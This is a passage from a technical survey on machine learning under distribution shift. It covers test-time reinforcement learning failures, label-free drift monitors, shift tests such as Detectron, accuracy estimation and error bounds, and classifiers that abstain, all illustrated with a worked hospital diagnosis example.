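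He et al. trained a small Qwen model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, rewards based on votes among the model's answers worked as well as rewards based on the true answers, but later the model's answers kept agreeing more while its accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings they found, this happened after about 1,000 steps. Other rewards based on the model's own confidence also failed, some by making answers very short and some by making them repetitive. When they trained on 25 problems one at a time with an entropy reward, the model's answers changed between right and wrong on only three.

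They still consider it safe to train on small test sets, because training on a few problems changes the model only locally. This training can help even when the model's initial answers to those problems are wrong. In their entropy experiment, training on such problems corrected the model's answers to two other problems.

Results for individual questions are less reassuring. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked each question during TTRL and classified 21.6% as degraded and only 0.7% as newly learned. The share of degraded questions varied greatly between models. On MATH-500, it was 53.8% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B, which already answered most of the questions reliably.

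The Llama model's overall accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Even if it answered all the other questions correctly, it must have been right at least about 11% of the time on the degraded ones. But a user who sees only the average would miss the damage. Lin and colleagues and He and colleagues therefore disagree less than it seems, since a small test set can prevent a drop in average accuracy without preventing drops on individual questions.

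Lin and colleagues propose the flip rate as a warning sign that needs no labels. It measures how often the majority answer to a question changes between training steps. On questions the Llama model later got wrong, 41.1% of its samples were still correct while the flip rate was high, compared with 3.3% after it fell. Their method reduces the rewards while the vote is unstable, gives a small reward to frequent minority answers, and skips some updates once a disputed vote has settled. It raised the average score over four tests from 24.1% to 29.2% for the Llama model and from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. However, the flip rate also falls when the right answer wins, so it only indicates when a vote is settling.

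Several other variants of TTRL also refine the vote. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for example, weights votes by the model's confidence in each reasoning step. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, this helped the Llama model but not Qwen2.5-7B. *MS-TTRL* (2026) observes that most existing methods still rely mainly on answer frequency. Rewards from outside the model, such as those from running a program or checking a formal proof, look more promising to He and colleagues. They remove the problem where such a check exists, but a diagnosis cannot be checked as easily.

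### Raising an alarm during adaptation

If adaptation may fail at any time, the user needs to know when to stop. Schirmer and colleagues propose a monitor that raises an alarm when the average error since the start of use exceeds the training error by more than a tolerance. With labels, the monitor would calculate an upper limit $U$ for the error on training data and, after each batch $t$, a lower limit $L_t$ for the average error so far. It raises an alarm when

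$$L_t>U+\text{tolerance}.$$

$L_t$ comes from a confidence sequence, a series of limits that are all valid at once with a stated probability. The user can therefore check after every batch without increasing the chance of a false alarm.

Without labels, the monitor uses the model's uncertainty, which is 1 minus the probability of the most likely label. It flags every input whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The errors in a batch are the flagged inputs, minus those that are flagged but correct, plus those that are unflagged but wrong. The last two numbers are unknown. Schirmer and colleagues assume that, on average over the stream,

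$$\text{flagged but correct}\;\le\;\text{flagged but correct in training}+\text{unflagged but wrong}.$$

If this holds, the average error is at least the share of test inputs that are flagged minus the share of training inputs that are flagged but predicted correctly. The monitor can estimate both shares and subtract a margin for sampling error from the difference.

The marker rule illustrates the assumption. The monitor flags carriers because the rule's predictions for them are less certain. Ill carriers, whose predictions are flagged but correct, make up 12% of training patients. At the test hospital, 40% of patients carry the marker, so the lower limit is $40\%-12\%=28\%$, ignoring sampling error.

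| Test hospital | Flagged but correct | 12% + unflagged but wrong | Lower limit | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 24% | 18% | 28% | 22% |
| Hidden age difference | 16% | 18% | 28% | 30% |
| Label shift | 36% | 36% | 28% | 28% |

Under covariate shift, the assumption fails and the "lower" limit lies above the true error. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm limit is 21%, and an alarm would be correct in all three hospitals. With a tolerance of 8 points, an alarm would be false under covariate shift. The user cannot check the assumption from the marker results, and Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that checking it requires labels from the test stream.

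Adaptation methods such as Tent make the model more confident over time, so a fixed threshold would flag fewer and fewer inputs. The monitor therefore sets a new threshold after each update by testing the current model on stored labelled training examples (1,000 in the experiments). A hospital that received only the finished model would not have these examples.

Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitor with Tent and three other adaptation methods, allowing a false alarm probability of 20%. It raised no alarm on ordinary ImageNet photographs or on satellite images where the error rose but stayed below the limit. It raised an alarm within 25 batches on severely noisy photographs. It also detected the collapse they had caused with the large step size, which is encouraging because the monitor relies on the predictions of the model that failed.

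The assumption generally held for adapted models after a short initial period, but not for an unadapted model under severe noise. For methods that adapt only the network's last layer, uncertainty did not separate right from wrong predictions well enough to trigger an alarm under a severe shift. The distance between an input's features and the nearest class centre worked better for these methods, so the monitor has to suit the adaptation method.

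An alarm can also come late, because the monitor tracks the average error since the start. Suppose the marker rule has had an error of 16% for 900 batches, and the error then jumps to 50%. Even with labels, the average would take another 156 batches to exceed 21%. Restarting the monitor every 100 batches would shorten the delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

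## Checking the result and choosing a model without test labels

Before relying on a model at a new hospital, the developer can check it against a batch of unlabelled test inputs. The easiest check is whether the inputs have changed. If they have, the developer can test whether the change is likely to cause errors, estimate how many, and compare candidate models. Labelling a few of the inputs with diagnoses can then resolve some of the remaining uncertainty.

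### Testing whether the inputs have changed

A two-sample test measures the difference between two sets of inputs and compares it with the differences expected by chance. For a single marker, the test can simply count carriers. If the test hospital had the same mix of patients as the training hospital, a sample of 25 would include nine or more carriers less than 5% of the time. If 40% of the test hospital's patients were carriers, it would include that many 73% of the time.

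For scans, a common choice is the classifier two-sample test:

1. Take equally many inputs from each hospital and record where each one comes from.
2. Train a classifier on half of them to tell the hospitals apart.
3. Measure its accuracy on the other half.
4. Report a shift if the accuracy exceeds 50% by more than chance would explain.

For the marker, the best such classifier is right 60% of the time. With 200 held-out patients, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, so 60% would be clear evidence of a shift.

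Kernel tests compute the maximum mean discrepancy, which is also used to align features, and compare it with the values obtained after randomly shuffling which input came from which hospital. Black-box shift detection instead compares the diagnostic model's outputs at the two hospitals, so it misses any change that leaves the distribution of outputs the same. It needs about 200 inputs to identify several artificial changes to images, according to *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022).

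A detected shift does not always harm a model's performance. If the test hospital's thermometer adds 0.01 degrees to every reading, a classifier can tell the hospitals apart perfectly from the last digit, although the diagnoses hardly change. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) criticises tests on inputs because they do not take the model's performance into account. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025), a model trained on hospital records from before 2018 predicted deaths within 14 days almost as well in later years, so an alarm about the newer patients would have been false.

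A test on the inputs can also miss a harmful shift. Suppose 20% of patients carry the marker in both hospitals, but the disease rate among carriers is 60% in the first and 40% in the second. The inputs have the same distribution in both, so no test on them can detect the shift. Yet the marker rule's error rises from 16% in the first hospital to 20% in the second, where predicting that everybody is healthy has an error of only 16%.

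### Testing whether the change is harmful

Ginsberg and colleagues look for test inputs on which the training data leave the answer open. Their test, Detectron, trains further models that fit the training data but contradict the deployed model on the test inputs:

1. Train a second model to predict the training labels and, as a much less important goal, to contradict the deployed model on the test inputs.
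2. Remove the test inputs on which it succeeds and train another model in the same way on the rest, up to a total of five.
3. Record the share of test inputs on which at least one of these models contradicts the deployed one.
4. Repeat the procedure 100 times with unseen training inputs in place of the test inputs. Raise an alarm if the share in step 3 is higher than in 95% of these repetitions.

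With $m$ test inputs, each contradiction has a weight of $1/(m+1)$ in the loss, so contradicting the deployed model on every test input counts for less than getting one more training example right.

In the earlier example of the laboratory device, the training readings leave a gap between 4 (healthy) and 6 (ill), and the model's cut-off is 5. If the test readings lie in this gap, a second model can use a cut-off of 4 and a third a cut-off of 6. Both fit the training data perfectly, and for every test patient, one of them disagrees with the first model. If the test readings lie in the same ranges as the training readings, no model can disagree with the first model on them without making training errors.

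The table shows how often Detectron found a shift in 100 random samples, compared with the best of the other tests in each row. The false alarm rate was 5%.

| Shift | Test inputs | Best other test | Detectron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, collected anew | 10 | 33% | 35% |
| | 50 | 74% | 92% |
| Tumour tissue, new hospital | 10 | 42% | 97% |
| | 50 | 89% | 100% |
| Heart disease records, new hospitals | 10 | 15% | 45% |
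| | 50 | 98% | 100% |

These figures are for the stronger of two variants, which uses the entropy of the models' average prediction instead of the share of contradictions. The result for ten tissue slides is impressive, but all three shifts were known to reduce accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that Detectron is sensitive, but it doesn't show that Detectron ignores harmless shifts.

Detectron would not raise an alarm about the marker. Both hospitals have many carriers, so a model that contradicts the marker rule on test carriers must also contradict it on training carriers, and the penalty for that is far larger than the reward for disagreeing on the test carriers. Yet the error rises from 16% to 22% even under covariate shift, because carriers are harder to diagnose and there are more of them at the test hospital. Detectron finds inputs on which the training data allow several answers,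 and a shift can be harmful without producing such inputs.

Detectron also needs the training data and some further training at the test hospital. D3M, Nguyen and colleagues' method, avoids this by learning a probability distribution over the parameters of the network's last layer. It draws many versions of that layer and records the largest share of inputs on which any version disagrees with the average prediction. It raises an alarm if this share is higher for the test inputs than for 90% of samples of held-out training inputs.

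D3M raised few false alarms on the hospital records from after 2018. When the model was trained only on patients aged 18 to 52 and the test data included other ages, accuracy fell and D3M detected the shift about as well as the other methods. With ten tissue slides, it detected the shift in 89% of samples, compared with 97% for Detectron. This comparison favours D3M, because its false alarm rate was 10%, while the Detectron figures match those Ginsberg and colleagues reported for Detectron's weaker variant at a false alarm rate of 5%. D3M's results vary a lot between training runs. With 20 heart patients, its average detection rate was 25%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points.

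### Estimating the error from confidence or agreement

Even a correct alarm does not measure how large the error is. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that one can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if the training distribution, the test inputs and the assumptions about the shift together determine $Q(y\mid x)$ completely. In general, estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best predictor. Importance weighting makes its assumption explicit, and its estimate for the marker rule is 22% under covariate shift and 28% under label shift. The methods below rely on assumptions about the model's behaviour that are harder to state.

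The simplest method averages the model's confidence $c(x)$, the probability it gives to its own prediction, and takes the average as the expected accuracy. Garg and colleagues' method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), chooses a threshold $t$ so that the share of training inputs below it equals the training error,

$$\Pr_P[c(x)<t]=R_P(h),\qquad\text{and estimates}\qquad R_Q(h)\approx\Pr_Q[c(x)<t].$$

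For example, if a model misdiagnoses 12% of held-out training scans, $t$ is set so that 12% of those scans have confidence below it. If 20% of the test scans have confidence below $t$, the estimated test error is 20%. A variant uses the entropy of the predictions instead of the confidence.

A third method trains two models on the same data with different random seeds and estimates their error as the share of test inputs on which they disagree. The estimate is accurate if the models' mistakes differ by the right amount.

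For the marker rule, whose true error is 22%, 28% or 30% in the three possible test hospitals, the estimates are as follows:

| Method | Estimated error |
|---|---|
| Average confidence | 22% |
| Thresholded confidence | 40% |
| Disagreement between two models | 0% |

Average confidence gives the correct error rate for the test hospital under covariate shift, because the model's probabilities of 60% and 90% are correct for the training hospital. ATC cannot match the training error of 16% exactly, so it gets as close as it can by putting all carriers, who are 20% of training patients, below the threshold. It therefore counts every carrier at the test hospital as an error. The two models both learn the marker rule, so they never disagree. A single marker is an unusually hard case for ATC and agreement, since both need predictions that vary from one patient to the next.

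On images and text, ATC did much better. Its estimates for newly collected ImageNet photographs were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.2 for disagreement between two models. For product reviews by new users, the figures were 1.6 and 17.9 points. But when familiar categories contained kinds of objects absent from the training data, ATC was off by 7 to 18 points and disagreement by 21 to 30.

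Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use agreement in a different way. In many data sets, models with higher training accuracy also have higher test accuracy, and the relationship is close to a straight line after a transformation $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function. The agreement between pairs of neural networks then follows almost the same line. Agreement needs no labels, so the developer can train several networks, fit

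$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{test agreement})=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{training agreement})+b,$$

and apply the same $a$ and $b$ to accuracy. With $a=0.9$ and $b=-0.4$, a network that is right on 90% of held-out training inputs should be right on about 77% of test inputs. If the agreements do not form a line, the accuracies usually don't either, which gives the developer a warning. Baek and colleagues do not claim that the pattern is universal, and it is absent from the tumour tissue data.

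### The disagreement-discrepancy bound

An estimate that is right on average can still be much too optimistic for one particular hospital. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, therefore look for an upper bound. Their method compares the deployed model $h$ with a second model $f$, the critic, through

$$\Delta(h,f)=\Pr_Q[h(x)\neq f(x)]-\Pr_P[h(x)\neq f(x)].$$

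The classical bound uses the maximum of this quantity too, but it adds the joint error $\lambda$, which nobody can measure. Rosenfeld and Garg start from the fact that if $y^*$ is the function that assigns the true labels, then $R_Q(h)=R_P(h)+\Delta(h,y^*)$. They then assume that the critic $h'$ they find is at least as bad for $h$ as the truth:

$$\Delta(h,y^*)\le\Delta(h,h').$$

Replacing one by the other and allowing for sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

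$$R_Q(h)\le\hat R_P(h)+\hat\Delta(h,h')+\sqrt{\frac{(n+4m)\log(1/\delta)}{2nm}}$$

for $n$ held-out training examples and $m$ test inputs. With 10,000 of each and $\delta=0.01$, the last term is 3.4 percentage points. With only 68 test inputs, it is at least 18 points.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the network's internal features, or only its final score for each label, on training and test inputs.
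2. Train a linear critic on them to agree with $h$ on the training inputs and disagree with it on the test inputs.
3. Repeat with different starting points and settings, and keep the critic with the largest discrepancy on held-out data.
4. Add this discrepancy and the sampling term to the held-out training error.

For the marker rule, the worst critic is "everybody is healthy", and its discrepancy is 0.20, as in the classical bound. Ignoring sampling error, the new bound is therefore 36%. The condition holds in all three hospitals, because the true error rises by 6, 12 and 14 points, all less than 20. But if the share of carriers stays at 20% and only their disease rate falls to 40%, the discrepancy is zero. The bound is then 16%, which is below the true error of 20%.

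Rosenfeld and Garg justify the condition on the grounds that the true labels are not chosen to make a particular model fail. The condition is plausible for many image tasks, where an object has the same name everywhere. It is less plausible after domain-adversarial training, which removes the differences between training and test features that a critic needs. In the earlier example where alignment made every test prediction wrong, the features had the same distribution in training and test, so no critic could find a discrepancy and the bound would be close to zero.

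In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) re-ran the method and its competitors on image data sets and one text data set. They also proposed a version of the bound that discounts disagreement where training and test inputs overlap. In the table, an estimate is safe if it does not exceed the true accuracy.

| Method | Average error of estimate | Safe estimates | Average overestimate of accuracy when unsafe | Safe after domain-adversarial training |
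|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.9 points | 10% | 11.9 points | 3% |
| ATC | 6.6 points | 29% | 8.2 points | 20% |
| Bound, critic uses features | 28.4 points | 100% | – | 100% |
| Bound, critic uses label scores | 15.3 points | 99% | 1.7 points | 75% |
| Overlap-aware bound, label scores | 11.9 points | 93% | 2.9 points | 73% |

ATC gives the most accurate estimates on average but overestimates accuracy in 71% of cases. According to Rosenfeld and Garg, these overestimates grow as the true accuracy falls, so the estimates are least reliable when a mistake matters most. They also tried to make the other methods safer with a correction learned from other data sets, but it did not achieve the desired reliability and made the estimates less accurate than Rosenfeld and Garg's own bound.

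The overlap-aware version is tighter because it assumes that, where the two distributions overlap, the model is wrong no more often on test inputs than on training inputs. In the hospital example, both hospitals have carriers and non-carriers. If all patients count as overlapping, the bound falls to 16%, which is below the true error in all three cases. The version in the experiments only reduces the weight of such inputs gradually, but 7% of its bounds still failed in ordinary training, compared with the 1% that $\delta$ allowed.

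The bound also depends on how well the developer trains the critic, since a weak critic makes the bound look tighter than it is. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) that, with more than two labels, minimising the losses of Ginsberg and colleagues and of Rosenfeld and Garg can produce a critic that does not maximise the discrepancy. Suppose there are ten labels and an input is twice as common in the test data as in training. The critic would raise the discrepancy by contradicting $h$ on that input. Yet if agreement and disagreement have equal weight, the loss of Ginsberg and colleagues is smallest when the critic gives 33% probability to $h$'s label and 7% to each of the other nine, so the critic predicts the same label as $h$.

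Marchant and colleagues replace the disagreement loss with $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the critic's probability for $h$'s label. Across 130 combinations of shift and model, the new loss gave the larger discrepancy almost 80% of the time. The bounds became more reliable, but for small $\delta$ the bounds from both losses still failed more often than they should. The new loss also raised Detectron's probability of ranking a shifted sample above an unshifted one from 82% to 91% in a test with ten patients and five levels of heart disease.

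### Large pretrained models

Models that start from the same pretrained network tend to make the same mistakes, which is a problem for methods based on agreement. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested three ways of making fine-tuned copies differ: starting from a random final layer, changing the order of the training data, and using different subsets of it. Only random final layers reliably made agreement and accuracy follow the same line. For CLIP on corrupted photographs, the accuracy estimates had a relative error of 15% with random final layers and 36% to 37% with the other two. Random final layers also worked best for GPT-2 and OPT, though the versions tested are small by current standards.

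A pretrained model can also help estimate the deployed model's accuracy. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the two models' predictions, giving more weight to whichever is more confident, and measures how often the deployed model agrees with the combination. The paper reports consistent improvements over earlier methods. However, if both models rely on the same misleading feature, their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy.

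Larger pretrained models do not make confidence trustworthy either. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared networks for satellite images under three kinds of corruption at five severity levels. In all 15 cases, networks pretrained on satellite images had less reliable probabilities than general-purpose ones. The satellite-pretrained networks were too confident, so their average confidence would overestimate their accuracy. The reliability of probabilities on clean images was a poor predictor of their reliability on corrupted ones.

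Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, correct the model's confidence separately for each label, because a single correction can hide large errors on rare labels. This also lets them estimate measures other than accuracy, such as the F1 score. But the correction comes from labelled training data, so it cannot detect a change in the disease rate among patients with a given marker result. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most work on estimating performance makes strong assumptions about the source of the change. The paper studies the case where the population and data quality change together.

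### Choosing among models

Importance-weighted validation is the most direct way to choose between models or settings under covariate shift. The developer trains each candidate on one part of the labelled data, calculates its weighted error on the rest, and keeps the candidate with the lowest weighted error. Under label shift, the developer uses label weights instead. In the hospital example, the marker rule has a lower weighted error than "everybody is healthy" with either set of weights, but the marker rule is the wrong choice if the hidden age difference is the true explanation.

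Sampling noise adds to this problem. If the validation data contain only ten carriers, each with a 60% probability of being ill, healthy carriers outnumber ill ones 17% of the time, and the developer will then pick the wrong rule even under covariate shift. Selection also makes the chosen model look better than it is. Among 20 equally good candidates whose estimated error rates have independent standard errors of 0.6 points, the lowest estimate is on average 1.1 points too low. With standard errors of 8 points, it is on average 15 points too low. The developer should therefore measure the chosen model's error again on records not used to choose it.

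Choosing the model with the highest average confidence favours overconfident models, so a model adapted with Tent would often be chosen. Recalibrating each candidate on training data only partly solves this problem, because the new probabilities may still be wrong for the test data.

A developer can also choose the model with the lowest disagreement-discrepancy bound. Among the four rules, this method selects the marker rule, whose bound is 36%, compared with 40% for "everybody is healthy". The method is risky when some candidates used domain-adversarial training, because their low discrepancy may only mean that they have discarded useful information.

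Agreement-on-the-line adds little to model selection. If test accuracy rises linearly with accuracy on held-out training data, the model that does best on the held-out data also does best on the test data, so the developer can choose it without looking at any test inputs. The method is useful for estimating that model's test accuracy.

Published comparisons often avoid these difficulties by using test labels to choose settings, which a developer cannot do in practice. This can greatly overstate accuracy. In Kim and colleagues' digit experiment, for example, accuracy was about 6 points lower when they chose the radii without test labels. It is fairer to measure a method's accuracy after choosing its settings without test labels. RLSbench did this, and Rosenfeld and Garg also chose their models' settings on held-out training data.

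### What a few diagnoses can settle

Suppose doctors at the test hospital diagnose $n$ randomly chosen patients. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of patients they find ill differs from the true share by $t$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$n=\frac{\log 40}{2t^2}\approx\frac{1.84}{t^2}.$$

Under covariate shift, 30% of the test hospital's patients are ill, and under label shift, 60% are. Estimating this share to within 15 points is enough to tell the two apart, and takes 82 diagnoses. The developer concludes that the change is covariate shift if the estimate is below 45%, and label shift otherwise. By the same formula, it takes about 2,050 diagnoses to estimate a model's error rate to within 3 points.

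| Purpose | Whom to diagnose | Hoeffding | Approximate actual need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell 30% ill from 60% ill | Random patients | 82 | 30 |
| Tell 40% ill from 60% ill among carriers | Random carriers | 185 | 65 |
| Tell 22% ill from 30% ill | Random patients | 1,153 | 320 |
| Measure the error rate to within 3 points | Random patients | 2,050 | 730–900 |

Hoeffding's inequality gives a cautious bound because it holds for any true rate. The last column uses the rates in the example and allows an error probability of about 5%. For instance, if the developer diagnoses 30 patients and concludes that the shift is label shift when at least 14 are ill, the probability of a mistake is below 5% under either assumption.

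The third row shows the limits of a small audit. In the hospital with the hidden age difference, 22% of patients are ill, so a developer with 82 diagnoses would probably accept covariate shift. The developer would then estimate the marker rule's error at 22%, when it is actually 30%.

Choosing a model takes fewer labels than measuring its error precisely. The marker rule and "everybody is healthy" disagree only about carriers, so diagnosing anyone else doesn't help the developer choose between them. The developer only needs to know whether more than half of the carriers are ill. With 185 diagnosed carriers, the developer can reliably tell a disease rate of 40% from one of 60%. A random sample would need about 460 patients to include that many carriers.

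The patients must be a random sample of the group in question, and patients diagnosed in routine care usually are not. Suppose doctors examine every carrier but only one in ten of the other patients. Under covariate shift, 53% of the examined patients are ill when the true share is 30%, so the developer would wrongly conclude that the hospitals differ by label shift. A developer who knows these examination rates can correct the estimate to 30% by giving each examined non-carrier a weight of 10.

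## Refusing to predict when the guarantee does not hold

When the developer cannot get even a few diagnoses from the test hospital, one remaining option is a predictor that can abstain, leaving some patients to a doctor. It can keep its errors low however much the inputs have changed, because it can abstain on patients whose diagnosis the training data do not determine. A useful guarantee must also limit how often it abstains, since abstaining on every patient would avoid all errors.

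### Rejecting single inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, call their version of this idea PQ learning, after the training and test distributions. The learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs. It returns a classifier $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs on which to use it, and rejects everything outside $S$. The correct labels must come from a single rule $f$ in a known class $H$, the same rule in both distributions. A PQ learner then guarantees, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for any $P$ and $Q$, that

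$$\Pr_P[x\notin S]+\Pr_Q[h(x)\ne f(x)\text{ and }x\in S]\le\epsilon.$$

The first term limits rejections at the training hospital, and the second limits errors at the test hospital. No learner can guarantee a low rejection rate at the test hospital, because every input there may be new. But the test hospital's rejection rate exceeds the training hospital's by at most the total variation distance between the input distributions. For inputs that are at most twice as common in the test data as in the training data, such as carriers, the rejection rate at most doubles.

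The error term measures mistakes as a share of all test patients. If the limit is 5% and the model makes predictions for only 10% of them, up to half of those predictions may be wrong.

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, has four steps:

1. Train $h$ on the labelled examples.
2. Find the rule $c$ in $H$ that contradicts $h$ on as many accepted test inputs as possible while agreeing with it on all the training inputs.
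3. If $c$ contradicts $h$ on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the test inputs, reject every input on which they disagree and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop.

In the laboratory device example, training readings run from 0 to 4 for healthy patients and from 6 to 10 for ill ones, and $h$ uses a cut-off of 5. Suppose 12% of test readings lie between 4 and 5 and 18% between 5 and 6. With $\epsilon=5\%$, Rejectron first finds the cut-off 6 and rejects the readings between 5 and 6. It then finds the cut-off 4 and rejects those between 4 and 5. Every cut-off that fits the training data now agrees with $h$ on the remaining 70% of test patients. Rejectron uses disagreements with $h$ to decide which patients to refuse, whereas Detectron uses similar disagreements to raise an alarm about the whole test set.

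The error limit holds because the true rule $f$ is itself one of the candidates in step 2, and it agrees with $h$ on all the training inputs, since both fit the training labels. If $h$ were wrong on accepted inputs that made up more than a share $\epsilon$ of the test set, $f$ would disagree with $h$ on those inputs, and the algorithm would not have stopped. Rejectron also never rejects a training input, so with enough training examples it will reject few future patients from the training hospital.

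This works even against an opponent who knows the classifier. A spammer who finds one misclassified image can send it thousands of times, and a rejection rule chosen without looking at the test inputs will accept every copy if it accepts that image. Rejectron uses the test inputs, which include the thousands of copies, and the true rule disagrees with $h$ on all of them.

For $n$ training examples, $n$ test inputs and a class of VC dimension $V$, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that errors stay below $2\epsilon^*$ and training rejections below $\epsilon^*$, where

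$$\epsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{8V\ln 2n}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

For cut-offs ($V=1$), 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the limits are 19% for errors and 9% for rejections. With a million examples they fall to 2.2% and 1.1%. Without shift, the error would shrink in proportion to $V/n$ instead of $\sqrt{V/n}$, but for some classes no PQ learner can improve on the square-root rate.

A second version, URejectron, ignores the labels. It looks for pairs of rules that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs, and rejects the inputs on which they disagree. It works with any classifier, including one that chooses among many labels, but it may reject inputs unnecessarily. In a small experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained on lower-case handwritten letters and mixed capitals into the test data. The simplest form of URejectron rejected mostly capitals and classified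 the rest with high accuracy.

### The labels must still agree

Rejecting inputs removes the need for a small discrepancy, but it does not help with the joint error, which the basic form of PQ learning assumes to be zero.

If the hospitals differ only in the disease rate among carriers, a learner that accepts nearly all training patients must also accept nearly all test patients, including those it now misdiagnoses. The assumption fails even without a shift, because no rule based on the marker diagnoses every patient correctly.

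Even small violations of the assumptions can greatly weaken the guarantee. Suppose ten rare kinds of patient each make up 1% of training patients and 10% of test patients. The training records list all of them as healthy, but one unknown kind is actually ill. A rule that is right about every test patient is wrong about only 1% of the training records. If the learner accepts all ten kinds, it misclassifies 10% of test patients. If it rejects all ten, it rejects 10% of training patients. If it rejects only some, the test error rate and the training rejection rate still add up to 10% in expectation. Goldwasser and colleagues prove more generally that if the best rule has an error of up to $\eta$ in both distributions, no learner can guarantee a sum much below $\sqrt\eta$.

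### Accepting or rejecting the whole test set

Rejectron repeatedly needs the best rule in a class, and finding it can take impractically long even for simple classes. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, therefore ask for a coarser decision. Their learner either rejects the whole test set or accepts it and returns a classifier. It must satisfy two conditions, each with probability at least $1-\delta$:

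- Soundness: if it accepts, the classifier's test error is at most $\epsilon$.
- Completeness: if the training and test inputs have the same distribution, it accepts.

The learner may reject a harmless shift, such as a thermometer reading 0.01 degrees too high. A later variant, tolerant testable learning, also requires the learner to accept whenever the two input distributions are close in total variation.

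The main method compares moments. A moment is the average of a product of input values, such as $x_1$, $x_1^2$ or $x_1x_2^2$, and its degree is the number of factors. The developer has to know the moments of the training distribution, which might be a normal distribution or a set of independent fair coin tosses. The test distribution can be anything. For some chosen degree $k$, the method has three steps:

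1. Calculate the moments of the test inputs up to degree $2k$, and reject the test set if any of them is too far from its expected value.
2. Otherwise, fit a polynomial $p$ of degree $k$ to the training labels, written as 1 and −1, by least squares.
3. Accept, and predict the sign of $p(x)$.

A simple case shows why matching moments can limit the error. Suppose a reading $x$ has a standard normal distribution in training, only patients with readings above 4 are ill, and the model classifies everyone as healthy. Its test error is the share of test readings above 4. The function $x^2/16$ is never negative and is at least 1 for these readings, so its average over test patients is at least as large as this share. If the average of $x^2$ among test patients is 1, as in training, the error is at most $1/16$, or 6.3%. If the average of $x^4$ is also 3, as in training, the error is at most $3/256$,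 or 1.2%, and matching the average of $x^6$ as well lowers the limit to 0.4%. These limits hold for every test distribution with those moments.

For other rules, the argument needs two "sandwiching" polynomials of degree $k$ that enclose the true rule $f$:

$$p_{\text{down}}(x)\le f(x)\le p_{\text{up}}(x)\ \text{ for every }x,\qquad\mathbb E_P\bigl[(p_{\text{up}}-p_{\text{down}})^2\bigr]\le\epsilon.$$

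Wherever the sign of $p$ is wrong, $p$ differs from $f$ by at least 1. Since $(a+b)^2\le2a^2+2b^2$, the test error is at most

$$\mathbb E_Q\bigl[(p-f)^2\bigr]\le2\,\mathbb E_Q\bigl[(p-p_{\text{down}})^2\bigr]+2\,\mathbb E_Q\bigl[(p_{\text{up}}-p_{\text{down}})^2\bigr].$$

The right-hand side contains only polynomials of degree up to $2k$, so if the moments match closely enough, it has nearly the same value under $P$, where the developer can bound it. The fitted $p$ is at least as close to the training labels as $p_{\text{down}}$ is, so the first expectation is at most $4\epsilon$ and the second at most $\epsilon$. The test error is therefore at most about $10\epsilon$, apart from sampling error. This argument relies on the sandwich holding at every input, because an approximation that is close to $f$ only on average in training could be far off at inputs that are rare in training and common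 in the test data.

The number of moments is the main obstacle in practice. Thirty inputs have about 46,000 moments up to degree 4 and 850 million up to degree 10. Klivans and colleagues found a shortcut for halfspaces, which predict "ill" when a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a cut-off. They estimate the boundary very precisely and count the test inputs in the narrow region where its position is still uncertain. If nearly all training labels are the same, the boundary is too hard to locate, and they use moments instead, as in the example with readings above 4. For normally distributed training inputs and an error of $\epsilon$, the running time with $d$ inputs falls from about $d^{1/\epsilon^2}$ to about $d^{\log(1/\epsilon)}$. At $\epsilon=5\%$, ignoring constants, the exponent falls from 400 to 3.

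The shortcut requires a halfspace that fits both distributions perfectly. The slower moment method also works when no rule fits both perfectly, but the limit on its error becomes a constant times the joint error, plus $\epsilon$. Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner of this kind can avoid an error proportional to the joint error. Since the developer still cannot measure the joint error, "accept" means only that nothing in the inputs is cause for concern.

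### New results in 2026

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that rejecting a whole test set is no easier than choosing which inputs to reject, at least when the training distribution can be anything. One direction of the equivalence is simple, because a PQ learner, which rejects individual inputs, can reject the whole test set if it would reject too many of them.

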